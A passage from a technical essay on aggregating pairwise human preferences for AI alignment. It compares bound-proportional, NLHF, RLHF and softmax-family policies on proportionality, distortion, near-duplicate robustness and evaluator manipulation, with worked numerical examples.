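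Kim and colleagues measure it by the *proportionality ratio*,

α = min_i π_i / w_i,

where the minimum covers every alternative that has supporters. If α is 0.8, the system shows a film with 20% of first places at least 16% of the time. The ratio cannot exceed 1, because the probabilities and the shares both add up to one, and it equals 1 only when π = w.

### The best worst-case ratio

Fix a policy and consider the smallest ratio that any distribution in the outer set could produce. For a single alternative, π_i / w_i is smallest when w_i is largest. The largest value of w_i in the outer set is u_i, because the bounds add up to at least 1 and the other alternatives can therefore take the remaining first places. The worst case for the policy is then

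t = min_i π_i / u_i.

This means that π_i ≥ t·u_i for every alternative. If we add these inequalities and write U for the sum of the bounds, we get 1 ≥ t·U. No policy can guarantee a ratio above 1/U, and the only one that guarantees exactly 1/U is

π_i = u_i / U.

This is the bound-proportional policy from the previous section. For the population of 100, the bounds are 55%, 45% and 25%, so their sum, U, is 1.25. The policy chooses A 44% of the time, B 36% and C 20%, and it guarantees a ratio of 0.8.

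The published paper states the objective with a maximum norm, which takes the largest ratio instead of the smallest and does not lead to this policy. In each of the two populations of 90 evaluators from the second section, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C and two thirds prefer B to C, so the bounds for A, B and C are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Under the printed objective, always choosing B would score 3, the highest possible, because at most a third of the evaluators can favour B. The bound-proportional policy would score 1, the lowest possible. The proofs use the smallest ratio, so the misprint does not affect them.

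### Exact limits instead of simple bounds

The derivation uses only the largest possible value of each w_i, so we can replace the outer set with the exact feasible set W(P). Let m_i be the largest share of first places that alternative i can have in W(P). The best policy gives alternative i a weight of m_i divided by the sum of all the m's, and it guarantees a ratio of one over that sum. We can find each m_i by solving one linear programme.

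Using the exact limits instead of the simple upper bounds changes nothing for up to four alternatives, because each bound is then exact on its own. With five, the difference can be large. In the earlier example, half of the evaluators rank the films B, X, C, A, D and the other half rank them A, X, D, B, C. The simple bounds are 50% for A, B and X, so the bound-proportional policy shows each of them a third of the time and guarantees a ratio of 2/3. The exact limits are 50% for A, 50% for B and zero for X, so with these the policy shows A and B half the time each and guarantees a ratio of 1.

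The exact set also contains information that the ratio ignores. In the four-film example, the upper bounds are 40% for A and 30% for each of the others, and in every population that fits the data, exactly 40% of evaluators favour A. Yet the best worst-case policy shows A only 31% of the time and each other film 23%. It moves probability from A to the other three in case their shares are at their upper bounds. A developer who thinks the system should match a known share has to add this as a separate condition. Fixing A at 40% and giving the others 20% each lowers the guarantee from 0.77 to 0.67.

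### Two axioms

Kim and colleagues prove that the bound-proportional policy meets two standard requirements of social choice theory. One is *monotonicity*, which requires that an alternative's probability never falls when some evaluators move it up in their rankings and change nothing else. If i moves up, its share against each rival stays the same or rises, so u_i cannot fall. Any other alternative j's results change only against i, where they cannot improve, so u_j cannot rise. Therefore i's probability, u_i / U, cannot fall.

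*Pareto efficiency*, as they define it, requires that if everyone prefers i to j, the policy gives i at least as much probability as j. In that case, P(j≻i) is zero, so u_j is zero and the policy never chooses j.

The version with exact limits also satisfies the second requirement, since m_j cannot exceed u_j. But it can violate monotonicity. Take the five-film example again and suppose that 10 of the 50 evaluators in the first half put C above X, so that they rank the films B, C, X, A, D. We can now replace these ten and ten evaluators from the other half with

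- ten who rank the films X, A, D, B, C, and
- ten who rank them B, C, A, X, D,

without changing any pairwise share. X could therefore have 10% of first places, and the five-film inequality from the section on the upper bound shows that it cannot have more. The exact limits are 50%, 50% and 10%, so the policy shows X about 9% of the time. If the ten evaluators then move X above C, we are back in the original example, where nobody can favour X, and its probability drops to zero. Support for X has grown and the system has stopped showing it.

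The inference is sound in both cases. When some evaluators placed X below C, it was possible that others placed X first, and it is no longer possible once those evaluators change their minds. Still, a rule under which an alternative loses by moving up is hard to defend to the people whose preferences it is meant to represent. With simple bounds, X keeps a third of the probability before and after the change, which satisfies monotonicity but gives X far more than it deserves. Developers with five or more alternatives have to choose between the better guarantee and monotonicity.

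### When the guarantee is high

Because U depends only on P, developers can calculate the guarantee before they deploy the policy. For the 20 MovieLens films, the bounds add up to about 3.8, which gives a guarantee of 0.26. A film that a fifth of the evaluators like best therefore appears at least 5% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also describe the populations in which U stays close to 1. They call an alternative δ-*dominated* if at least a share δ of the evaluators prefers some single rival to it. A δ-dominated alternative has a bound of at most 1 − δ. Any other alternative loses to the most common favourite among at least the people who favour it, so its bound is at most 1 minus the largest top-choice share. The bound of the most common favourite is, for the same reason, at most 1 minus the second-largest share. If N alternatives are not δ-dominated and the two largest shares are w⁽¹⁾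 and w⁽²⁾, then

U ≤ (N − 1)(1 − w⁽¹⁾) + (1 − w⁽²⁾) + (M − N)(1 − δ).

The guarantee is therefore strong when one group makes up nearly the whole population, or when large majorities reject all but a few alternatives. If evaluators unanimously reject all but two alternatives, U is 1 and the policy is exactly proportional. For the population of 100, setting δ to 0.75 makes C the only dominated film. The formula then gives U ≤ 0.55 + 0.70 + 0.25 = 1.50, or a ratio of at least 0.67, while the true guarantee is 0.8. The analyst does not have the top-choice shares used in the formula, so it shows when the method works well but cannot replace calculating U.

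To see how much is lost by using the formula, Kim and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 evaluators whose rankings combined a common set of rewards with individual noise. With 20 alternatives, 1/U averaged 0.34, but the formula guaranteed only 0.13.

With limited data, we can replace the bounds with the corrected upper limits from the previous section, and the guarantee then holds with the same confidence as those limits. For the population of 100, with 100 answers per pair, the limits are 67%, 57% and 35%, which add up to 1.59. The resulting policy is 42%, 36% and 22%, almost the same as with unlimited data, but the guarantee falls from 0.80 to 0.63. Collecting more answers here would therefore mainly strengthen the guarantee and change the policy very little.

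### A limit for every rule that uses only P

No rule that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee a ratio above 2/M for every population. Suppose the evaluators split evenly on every pair. Any policy the rule returns gives at least one alternative a probability of 1/M or less. As the second section showed, these data are compatible with a population in which half of the evaluators rank that alternative first and half rank it last. The ratio for that alternative is then at most (1/M) / (1/2) = 2/M.

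The bound-proportional policy reaches this limit. For any two alternatives, u_i ≤ P(i≻j) and u_j ≤ P(j≻i), so u_i + u_j ≤ 1. If we add this up over all M(M−1)/2 pairs, each bound appears M − 1 times, which gives

(M − 1)·U ≤ M(M − 1)/2, and therefore U ≤ M/2.

The guarantee 1/U is then at least 2/M. No other rule has a better worst case over all populations, although the version with exact limits does better on some data, as in the five-film example.

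The limit is 1 for two alternatives, 2/3 for three and 0.1 for 20. Language models have a practically unlimited number of possible responses, so the limit alone guarantees almost nothing for them. A guarantee is useful only if nearly all possible responses have bounds close to zero, which is plausible for nonsense but not for the many sensible ways to word the same answer.

### Measuring the error in other ways

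The ratio directly penalises a policy only for giving a group too little. A cut from 2% to 1% also counts the same as a cut from 50% to 25%. Someone who cares more about the total error could use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between π_i and w_i. This is the amount of probability that the policy puts on the wrong alternatives.

With three films, every feasible w comes from the bounds by subtracting amounts that add up to U − 1, and each corner of the triangle W(P) takes the whole amount from one film. If a policy subtracts d_i from the bound of film i, its distance from the corner that takes everything from i is U − 1 − d_i. The largest of the three distances is smallest when the d's are equal, so the best policy is

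π_i = u_i − (U − 1)/3.

One policy subtracts the same amount from each bound, while the bound-proportional policy divides each bound by the same number. Subtracting equally reduces low bounds by a larger proportion than high ones, so films with low bounds lose proportionally more. The table compares several policies for the pairwise shares of the two populations of 90.

| Policy | A | B | C | Worst ratio | Worst total variation |
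|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound-proportional | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Equal subtraction | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Top-choice shares of Population 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Top-choice shares of Population 2 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always A (unregularised RLHF, NLHF) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.67 |

The top two policies differ by less than six percentage points for any film, and both are much safer than the rest. Equal subtraction gives exactly 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9.

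This is also the average of all the distributions in W(P) if we treat them as equally likely, because the average of the points in a triangle is the average of its corners. Work on voting with incomplete ballots uses both approaches. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) contrasts methods that assume the worst possible completion of the ballots with methods that either assume the missing pairwise preferences are uniformly distributed or predict them from the observed ones.

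Averaging avoids the pessimism of the worst case, but the result can depend on what we treat as equally likely. With three films, each w corresponds to exactly one profile, so averaging over distributions gives the same result as averaging over profiles. With four or more, some values of w fit many more profiles than others, so the two averages can differ, and the data cannot determine which is right.

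### Worst-case totals and regret

*A Non-parametric Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data* (Farias, Jagabathula and Shah, 2009) addresses the similar problem of predicting a shop's revenue from a selection of products it has never offered. Sales data do not determine the distribution of customers' rankings, so the method computes the lowest expected revenue over all distributions that fit the data. Pairwise comparisons are one kind of data it can use.

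For example, suppose A and B cost £5 each, C costs £10, and everyone in the population of 100 buys their favourite. Between 0% and 25% like C best, so the average revenue per customer is between £5 and £6.25, and the worst-case prediction is £5. The calculation is the linear programme from the third section with revenue as the objective. Like the earlier programme, it may have no solution when the data are noisy (*Dynamic Data-Driven Estimation of Non-Parametric Choice Models*, 2017).

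Farias and colleagues tested their method on sales of small SUVs at a US carmaker's dealerships. Its predictions of the share of visitors who would buy were about 20% more accurate than those of two standard parametric models, which is good evidence that the method predicts totals well. They also show that the worst-case distribution is essentially the one with the fewest different rankings, so it becomes more complex only as the data require. But a distribution with few rankings may still describe people's preferences poorly. For example, the £5 prediction comes from a population in which nobody favours C.

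We can choose a policy the same way, replacing revenue with the share of evaluators who get their favourite, Σ π_i w_i. For the population of 100, the policy with the best worst case shows A and B half the time each and never shows C. At least 37.5% of evaluators then get their favourite, compared with 34.4% under the bound-proportional policy. The gain is small, and because the guarantee covers only the overall share, it allows a policy under which C's supporters, who could be a quarter of the population, never get their favourite.

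A worst-case prediction may also be a poor basis for a decision. *A Nonparametric Approach with Marginals for Modeling Consumer Choice* (2022), which takes the same approach to a different family of choice models, cites Sturt's 2021 work on when a shop can rely on such predictions to choose its products.

*Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (Lu and Boutilier, 2011) describes how to choose a single winner when voters have revealed only part of their preferences. A candidate's *maximum regret* is the furthest its score could fall below the best score under any completion of the votes, and the candidate with the smallest maximum regret wins. The paper gives polynomial-time algorithms for several voting rules and shows how regret can be used to decide what to ask voters next.

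We can apply this to plurality by treating the feasible distributions as the possible completions. In the population of 100, A could trail B by up to 15 percentage points in first places, B could trail A by up to 35, and C could trail A by up to 55, so A has the smallest maximum regret. With the pairwise shares from the two populations of 90, A's maximum regret is zero, because A has at least a third of first places and neither rival can have more than a third. A is therefore certain to be a plurality winner, even though its share of first places could be anywhere between one third and two thirds.

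This is a sensible way to choose one film for everyone, but not to represent a divided population, because it gives everything to the winner. The original setting is also easier. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Winner Determination for Single- and Multi-winner Social Choice* (Lu, 2020) describes the input as partial rankings. Each voter's answers limit how that voter's ranking can be completed, whereas pooled shares don't show which answers came from the same voter.

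Worst-case rules also give influence to whoever decides which comparisons to collect. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) finds that the minimax-regret versions of all the common voting rules it considers are vulnerable to this. The bound-proportional policy is too, because that person can favour an alternative by leaving out the comparison with its strongest rival. For example, if nobody asks the population of 100 about A against B, A and B each have a bound of 75%, and B's probability rises from 36% to 43%.

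Such guarantees also apply only to the set of options for which they were calculated. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of available policies does not generally transfer to another. The paper therefore tries to learn each stakeholder's utilities, which remain valid when the options change. Developers who kept the full table of pairwise shares, and not just the policy, can recalculate the bounds without new data if C is no longer an option for the population of 100. The policy then becomes exactly proportional, at 55% for A and 45% for B.

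### Choosing one population that fits

Developers could pick one population that reproduces P and act as if it were real, instead of hedging against the whole set. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) does this with an *ensemble*, a small collection of reward functions with weights that add up to one. Each function ranks the responses to every prompt, much as an evaluator would. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that rank one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The ensemble's error ε is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

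For a single prompt with 20 responses, an ensemble of 191 functions can reproduce the pairwise shares P exactly, for the same reason as in the linear programme of the third section. Halpern and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find such an ensemble in general unless P = NP, even if it knows all the shares. Such an algorithm could also solve NP-hard problems similar to the linear ordering problem.

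Approximate calibration requires far fewer functions. Suppose the ensemble consists of the preferences of k annotators drawn at random. If a share p of the population prefers the first response, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1−p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some draw must do at least as well as the average, so an ensemble with a mean squared error of at most ε exists if k is at least 1/(4ε). For a typical error of ten percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 functions are enough, regardless of the number of prompts and responses. But drawing this ensemble requires the annotators' complete preferences, which developers do not have, so the proof does not give a practical way to find it.

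Another theorem concerns extreme views. Halpern and colleagues call a function an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random annotator exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate by more than (β + 1)√ε. For β of at least 2, outliers carry at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most

(√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

We learn little from this about a population whose members often disagree. Suppose 75% of annotators side with the majority on every pair. Every function then disagrees with at least 25% of the answers. With β = 3, a function would have to disagree with more than 75% of the answers to count as an outlier, and outliers could still have half the weight. With β = 4, no function could be an outlier.

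According to the last theorem, the number of labelled pairs needed to estimate the error reliably grows roughly in proportion to the number of functions times a standard measure of their complexity. Because only a few annotators judge each pair, the measured error is too high on average, but by the same amount for every ensemble. Developers can therefore still compare ensembles, even with one answer per pair.

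None of these results concerns first choices. A system could draw a function at random according to the weights and return the response that function ranks highest. This is a random dictatorship in the population that the ensemble represents. The two populations of 90 have the same pairwise shares, so each is a perfectly calibrated ensemble for those shares. If the developers' algorithm finds Population 2 but the real evaluators are Population 1, the system never shows B, the favourite of a third of the evaluators. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise calibration does not guarantee accurate shares for larger sets of responses.

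Kim and colleagues interpret their method as selecting a structured solution to the same problem. This is true for three alternatives, where some population that fits the comparisons always has top-choice shares equal to the bound-proportional policy. It can fail with four alternatives. In the four-film example, the policy gives A 31%, but A is the top choice of 40% of people in every population that fits.

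With three films, developers can have both properties by looking for a calibrated ensemble whose top-choice shares match a cautious policy. For the two populations of 90, an ensemble with first choices of 50%, 25% and 25% reproduces P exactly and has the best possible worst-case ratio. Unlike a single policy, an ensemble also lets a system show the user several functions' preferred responses side by side, combine them into one answer, or offer a choice of perspectives. When users can see several answers at once, it matters less whether the weights match the true shares of first choices.

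### Near-duplicates

All the policies so far treat the list of alternatives as given. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer A and 40% prefer B. The bound-proportional policy is exactly 60 to 40. Now replace A with ten slightly different versions, all of which the same 60% prefer to B, and suppose evaluators split evenly between any two versions. Each version has a bound of 50%, because it now has rivals that it only ties with, and B still has 40%. The bounds add up to 5.4, and B's probability falls to

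0.4 / 5.4 ≈ 7%.

With two versions of A, B would have 29%, and with a hundred it would have less than 1%, even though nobody has changed their mind about B. A random dictatorship would still choose B 40% of the time, however many versions there are.

As with the two cuts of film A in the fourth section, P does not show that the versions are duplicates. The same pairwise shares could come from a population in which everyone ranks six of the ten versions above B and four below it, with different versions above B for different people, so that nobody favours B. They could also come from a population in which half of the evaluators favour one particular version. The policy guards against that possibility for each of the ten versions, which leaves less for B. Averaging over the outer set gives B about 9%, which is hardly better.

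*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the same problem for reward models. In social choice theory, a voting rule is *independent of clones* (Tideman, 1987) if adding a copy of a candidate does not change the outcome. Responses from a language model are seldom exact copies, so Procaccia and colleagues require that adding a very similar response change the fitted rewards only slightly. They prove that the standard method with regularisation fails this test, as the colour example in the first section suggests.

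Their remedy weights each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space, for example using a language model's embeddings. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. If three responses sit at three corners of a square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If another response appears right next to one of those with weight 0.375, the two near-duplicates have a combined weight of about 0.42, and the other two responses still have 0.34 and 0.24. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this makes the fitted rewards robust to near-duplicates, provided that similar responses have similar value to every annotator.

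Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the theorem with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After near-duplicates were added to the data, the topic the standard method rewarded most changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same. The example shows that the problem can arise with real text but, as they say, not how common near-duplicates are in practice.

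The weights reduce a duplicate's influence on a Borda score because the score is an average over rivals. They don't work the same way for an upper bound, which is a minimum, so a rival with a tiny weight can still determine it. Developers could instead multiply each final bound by the weight of its alternative. If the ten versions of A together occupy half of the space and B occupies the other half, B's probability becomes 44%, much closer to 40% than before. It is still slightly too high because the bounds of the versions of A have fallen from 60% to 50%.

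But this correction adjusts a response's probability by its position, when the policy should reflect how many people support it. If the three films in the two populations of 90 have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, B's probability falls from 25% to 18% only because of its position in the space, even though none of the films are duplicates. In reward fitting, the weights only affect how much each comparison counts, so they distort the result less.

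Procaccia and colleagues also suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative, which works better for the bounds. In the example with ten versions, every version wins 60% of its comparisons with B. If developers merge the versions and ignore comparisons among them, they recover the original two alternatives and the exact 60-to-40 policy. Grouping also helps when comparisons are missing, because a group appears in many comparisons even when each member appears in only one.

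Merging is safe only if evaluators rank the members of a group next to each other. Suppose half of the population ranks three responses in the order A₁, B, A₂ and the other half ranks them A₂, B, A₁. Everyone's favourite is a version of A, but each version wins only half of its comparisons with B. The bound on the merged alternative's share is therefore 50%, although its true share is 100%, and the policy gives B half of the probability even though nobody likes it best. Because two responses can have equal results against B without being interchangeable, developers have to establish interchangeability from the content of the responses or by asking the same people about both.

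## What does proportionality cost in majority support, and can groups exploit it?

In the population of 100, film A beats both of its rivals by majority, but the bound-proportional policy shows it only 44% of the time. The policy shows film C 20% of the time, although C loses to both rivals by 75 to 25. A rule is *Condorcet consistent* if, whenever some option beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), the rule chooses it with probability 1. NLHF is Condorcet consistent, and Kim and colleagues prove that no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee every group even a small fraction of its share.

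The proof needs only two alternatives. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer A and 40% prefer B. A Condorcet-consistent rule must always choose A, so B has a 0% chance of being chosen instead of 40%, and the proportionality ratio is zero. Better data would not help, because with two alternatives P already determines the top-choice shares.

Even a policy that only partly favors the majority can lose much of its proportionality. If it gives the Condorcet winner c a probability of 1 − ε, the other alternatives share the remaining ε but hold 1 − w_c of the first places. At least one of them must then have a ratio of probability to first-place share of ε/(1 − w_c) or less. In the population of 100, B and C could together hold up to 70% of first places, so a policy that shows A 90% of the time cannot guarantee a ratio above 1/7.

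### The case for each side

The argument for majority choice is that no other policy can beat it. "Always A" and the bound-proportional policy choose the same film 44% of the time. A random evaluator prefers A in another 35% of cases and the other film in the remaining 21%.

The argument for proportional choice is that under "always A", between 45% and 70% of the evaluators never see their favourite film. But proportional choice also shows films that most evaluators rank last, such as film C.

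Exact proportionality also disadvantages compromise options. Suppose half of the evaluators rank three films A, X, B and the other half rank them B, X, A. A random dictatorship never shows X, even though nobody ranks it last. The bound-proportional policy shows X a third of the time, but only because the evenly split comparisons are consistent with half of the evaluators ranking it first.

### Which rule does more good on average?

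Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge rules by users' average utility. Each person has a utility v between 0 and 1 for every alternative and chooses i over j with probability σ(s(v_i − v_j)). A larger s makes the answers more reliable. At s = 5, someone who values one alternative at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. (The paper calls s β, but β has a different meaning later in this section.) A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the method's policy, with unlimited data and the population that makes this ratio largest.

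Some distortion is unavoidable. With s = 5, suppose 2.5% of people value alternative a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The few confident answers in favour of a balance the many almost random answers against it, so every pair splits evenly. On average, a is worth about 2.5 times as much as any other alternative, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. If each person answers only one question and there are many alternatives, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

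D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.5 for s = 5 and 5.0 for s = 10.

NLHF achieves exactly this limit. The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and s is ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s. From this, Gölz and colleagues derive

P(i≻j) − 1/2 ≤ s · (V_i/4 − ℓ·V_j),

where V is an alternative's average utility. The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. If we average the inequality over the choices of these two policies, the left side is at least zero. NLHF's average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times the best possible, and 1/(4ℓ) is D(s).

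The corresponding proof for Borda uses the inequality twice, which gives an upper limit of D(s)² on Borda's distortion. For large s, that distortion is at least about s, which is twice NLHF's.

RLHF can do much worse when a penalty keeps it close to a reference model. Let s be 10, and suppose 999 people in 1,000 value response c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while the remaining person values only b. On average, a is worth 100 times as much as b. But b wins 0.10% of its comparisons with c and a wins only 0.06%, because the remaining person nearly always chooses b. If c appears in the comparisons more than about 1,100 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c dominate the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a. If the reference model almost never produces c, the penalty effectively limits RLHF to a and b, and its output is b. NLHF's limit of D(s) still holds. The example requires a large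 mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be without one.

The bound-proportional policy has no comparable guarantee in this model because, as with the labelling errors discussed earlier, small error rates add up over many alternatives. If everyone values one of M alternatives at 1 and the rest at 0, the policy's distortion is

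1 + (M − 1)·e^(−s).

At s = 5, this is 1.13 for 20 alternatives but almost 8 for 1,000.

However, NLHF's guarantee depends on people making mistakes, because how often they make them indirectly shows how much they care. As answers become more reliable, D(s) grows without limit, so NLHF guarantees nothing when answers are error-free. Suppose 51% of people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, and 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. With error-free answers, NLHF always chooses A, for an average utility of 0.005. Always choosing B would give 0.49, and choosing A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time would give 0.24. Proportional choice is much safer here because a large group that might care a great deal always has some influence on the outcome.

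Proportionality offers less protection to small groups. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst-case distortion of a random dictatorship is unbounded. This happens when a small group has a very strong preference and an overwhelming majority mildly disagrees. The paper also fits utilities to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. On all four data sets, a random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. This is some reassurance for proportionality, but it assumes utilities are a weighted sum of known features.

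A policy that does well on average can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that NLHF's guarantee covers the whole population but not its subgroups. Their method trains one policy that responds to the groups a user belongs to, and it asymptotically achieves D(s) for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The method requires knowing each user's groups during both training and use, so a developer with only pooled comparisons cannot use it.

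### Policies in between

Kim and colleagues propose a family of policies that runs from proportional choice to majority choice:

π_i = u_i·exp(βu_i) / Σ_j u_j·exp(βu_j).

At β = 0, this is the bound-proportional policy. As β grows, the exponential factor gives more weight to alternatives with high bounds, and in the limit the policy always chooses the one with the highest bound, as the minimax rule does. That limit is Condorcet consistent, because a Condorcet winner's bound is above 1/2 and every rival's is below 1/2. The table shows the results for the population of 100.

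| β | A | B | C | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 52% | 35% | 13% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 76% | 23% | 2% | 0.07 |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

The smallest group pays first. Between β = 0 and β = 2, B loses one percentage point and C loses seven.

We can calculate how large β must be to give a Condorcet winner i a chosen probability q. Every rival j satisfies u_j ≤ P(j≻i) = 1 − P(i≻j) ≤ 1 − u_i. The function x·exp(βx) increases with x, so the rivals' terms in the denominator add up to at most (M − 1)(1 − u_i)·exp(β(1 − u_i)). The winner therefore has a probability of at least q if

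β ≥ log[ (q/(1 − q)) · (M − 1) · (1 − u_i)/u_i ] / (2u_i − 1).

With ten alternatives, a winner's bound of 0.6 and q = 0.9, the right side is log(54)/0.2, or about 20. This is the smallest value that works for every such population, since all nine rivals can have bounds of exactly 0.4. Kim and colleagues' condition requires a larger β, about 37, because they use only the fact that each rival's bound is below 1/2. Their proof also drops a factor of u_i, but 37 is still more than enough here.

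The β needed to give the leader 90% rises steeply as the contest gets closer, reaching about 108 for a 51-to-49 split between two alternatives. At β = 20, the leader of that split gets 61%, which would fall to 39% if two evaluators in a hundred switched sides. A moderate β therefore follows clear majorities and largely avoids the instability that Kim and colleagues object to in RLHF and NLHF.

### Orderings that contradict the majority

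Even at a high β, the policy can order some alternatives differently from the majority. Kim and colleagues give an example in which 30% of evaluators rank three alternatives A, B, C; 10% rank them B, C, A; 30% rank them C, A, B; and 30% rank them C, B, A. C beats A by 70 to 30 and B by 60 to 40, and A beats B by 60 to 40, so the majority order is C, A, B. But A's lowest share in any pairwise comparison is 30% and B's is 40%, so the policy gives B a higher probability than A for every finite β. At β = 0, B gets 31% and A gets 23%, although three times as many evaluators rank A first.

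The family therefore violates *pairwise majority consistency*, Ge and colleagues' requirement that a rule's ranking agree with the majority on every pair whenever the majority preferences form a ranking. The limit satisfies the requirement, but only because A and B tie at zero.

When the majority preferences form a cycle, a high β can favour an alternative that loses to all the others. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 65 to 35, and a fourth alternative, D, loses to all three by 55 to 45. D has a bound of 45% and the others have bounds of 35%. The bound-proportional policy gives D 30%, and as β increases, D's probability approaches 100%. Developers who want to respect the majority should check for a Condorcet winner before raising β.

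### What a group can gain by lying

The analysis so far assumes that evaluators answer truthfully, but those who know how the developers use their answers may have reason to lie. Kim and colleagues consider the case where the people who rank alternative k first can report any rankings they like, while everyone else is honest. Let w_k be this group's share of the population. A rule has *population-bounded manipulability* if the group can never raise the rule's probability of choosing k above γ₁w_k + γ₂, for fixed numbers with γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Under such a rule, a group can be certain of getting its favourite only if it makes up the whole population.

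To prove that the bound-proportional policy has this property, let u′ be the bounds that we would calculate from the reported answers. The policy then gives k a probability of

π′_k = u′_k / (u′_k + Σ_(j≠k) u′_j).

The group's members already prefer k to everything else, so lying cannot improve k's results, and u′_k ≤ u_k. The supporters of each rival j still rank j first, so u′_j ≥ w_j. The rivals' bounds therefore add up to at least 1 − w_k. The fraction rises with u′_k and falls as the rivals' bounds rise, which gives

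π′_k ≤ u_k / (u_k + 1 − w_k) ≤ (1 + w_k)/2.

The second inequality is equivalent to (1 − w_k)(1 + w_k − u_k) ≥ 0, which holds because u_k is at most 1. The property therefore holds with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1/2.

If a group makes up 20% of the population and its favourite has a bound of 50%, the limit is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 38.5%. The simpler limit, (1 + w_k)/2, is 60%.

Neither RLHF nor NLHF has this property. Kim and colleagues illustrate this for RLHF with the population of 100, where B's 45 supporters honestly rank the films B, A, C. If they report B, C, A instead, A's Borda score falls from 1.30 to 0.85, C's rises from 0.50 to 0.95, and B's stays at 1.20. RLHF without a penalty then switches from always choosing A to always choosing B.

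Their example for NLHF is a near tie. A has slightly more than a third of first places, B slightly less and C exactly a third. Each film's supporters split evenly between the other two films. If C's supporters all claim to prefer B to A, the majority preferences form a cycle in which B beats A by a wide margin and the other two results are very close. The maximal lottery gives C a probability proportional to that wide margin. The table shows the results for both examples. For the near tie, it puts A one percentage point above a third and B one point below.

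| Rule | Film B in the population of 100: honest, then manipulated | Film C in the near tie: honest, then manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised RLHF | 0%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| NLHF | 0%, 40% | 0%, 94% |
| Softmax family, β = 20 | 10%, 96% | 32%, 49% |
| Bound-proportional (β = 0) | 36%, 45% | 33%, 37% |

As the near tie approaches an exact tie, C's probability under NLHF approaches 100%, so a third of the population can give C almost all the probability by lying. The same lie fails under Borda because it makes B the winner. Another drawback of favouring the majority is that, at β = 20, a group that can change which alternative has the highest bound can gain almost as much as under Borda.

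### What the limit leaves out

The limit applies to k's total probability, not to how much the group gains by lying. If every evaluator ranks k second and 20 rivals are each ranked first by 5% of evaluators, k's limit is 95%, and k gets 49% of the probability without anyone lying.

It also assumes that people care only about their favourite. In the population of 100, lying by B's supporters raises B's probability from 36% to 45%, but it also lowers A's from 44% to 30% and raises that of C, their least favourite, from 20% to 25%. Suppose they value B at 1, C at 0 and A at some v in between. The lie changes their expected utility by 0.09 − 0.14v, so they gain only if v is below about 0.64.

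Several groups may also lie at once. If they all still rank their favourites first, the same formula holds with the reported bound u′_k in place of u_k, but the reported bound can be higher than the honest one. Suppose A's 30 supporters respond to B's supporters by reporting the ranking A, C, B. The policy then gives A 23%, B 35% and C 42%, even though 75 of the 100 evaluators honestly rank C last. A's supporters would have done better by staying honest, which would have given A 30%.

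The definition doesn't cover a coalition of people with different favourites, but we can extend the proof to one. If the coalition has a combined share w_S and promotes one of its members' favourites, the honest groups' bounds still sum to at least 1 − w_S, so that alternative's probability cannot exceed (1 + w_S)/2. This may be a weak limit, because a coalition can be much larger than any group with a single favourite.

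The definition also does not show whether one person has a reason to lie, because that depends on how many others tell the same lie. In the population of 100, the first 20 supporters of B who switch to B, C, A have no effect, because A's bound still comes from its comparison with B. Each further supporter who switches lowers A's bound by one percentage point.

### Rules that never reward lying

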